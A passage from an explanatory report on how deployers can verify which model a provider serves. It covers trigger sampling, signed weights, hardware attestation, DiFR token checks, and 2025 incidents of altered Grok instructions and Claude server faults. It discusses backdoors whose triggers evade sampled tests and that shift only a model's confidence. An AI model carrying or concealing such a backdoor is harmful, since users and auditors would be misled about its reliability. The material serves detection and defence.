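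A provider can make testing harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there.

Even if the provider is honest, a sample of 200 live requests has only an 18% chance of containing a trigger that appears in one request in 1,000. If the sample did contain the trigger, the text-based tests would still probably miss a backdoor that changes only the model's confidence, because the chosen answer would stay the same.

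### Signed weights and hardware attestation

Deployers could avoid some of this statistical work by checking cryptographically which model they are running. The publisher of an open-weight model can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and sign it. Before loading the model, the deployer recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. This detects any alteration made after signing, including a backdoor too subtle for the other tests. It can't detect tampering that the publisher signed unknowingly. Anyone who fine-tunes the model also has to sign the new version, and the deployer has to decide whether to trust that signature.

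A deployer that uses a hosted model can't calculate the hash itself, but hardware attestation lets the provider's processor do it. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that other software can't alter, and the processor signs a report of the program and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 16% longer to arrive, but total output fell by less than 3%. Adoption is the greater obstacle, because providers have to offer the service and publish enough of their software for others to check the report. Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

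Attestation, like a proof of correct computation, doesn't show whether the model's confidence is sound. But if an auditor has measured a model's calibration, an unchanged hash shows that the service still uses the weights the auditor tested, even if those weights are secret. The attestation report would also have to cover the standing instructions and server settings.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, offer a software check for deployers that have a trusted copy of the model. Rounding differences can change a token and everything after it, so comparing the text exactly isn't enough. Cai and colleagues found no exact match between hosted services and a local copy on 100 prompts, even when both always chose the most probable token. In *DiFR*, both copies use the same random numbers to choose tokens, and the trusted copy checks each token given the text before it. More than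 98% of the tokens then match. The check detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and in Llama-3.1-8B it detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens.

It can check real answers after the service gives them, so it doesn't depend on test prompts that a provider might recognise. If the answers include token probabilities, the deployer can compare these as well, and a trigger that sharply lowered the model's confidence would stand out in a single answer.

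### Unauthorised changes and faults in 2025

Unauthorised changes to deployed models have already happened. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third. The changes affected Grok on X, so testing xAI's separate service for developers might not have detected them.

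The Grok incidents were not reported as attacks on confidence, but they involved the kind of access an attacker would need to shift a model's stated confidence with a simple instruction, as Obadinma and Zhu did in their experiments. The papers describe no documented case of such an attack. The audits of live services could not have identified one because none of them compared confidence with accuracy.

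Accidental faults can look like tampering from outside. Chauvin and colleagues report that faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one fault prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens, which led to Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. Such a fault could also lower sampling agreement by making repeated answers disagree. A deployer that detects such a change would need the provider's records to find the cause.
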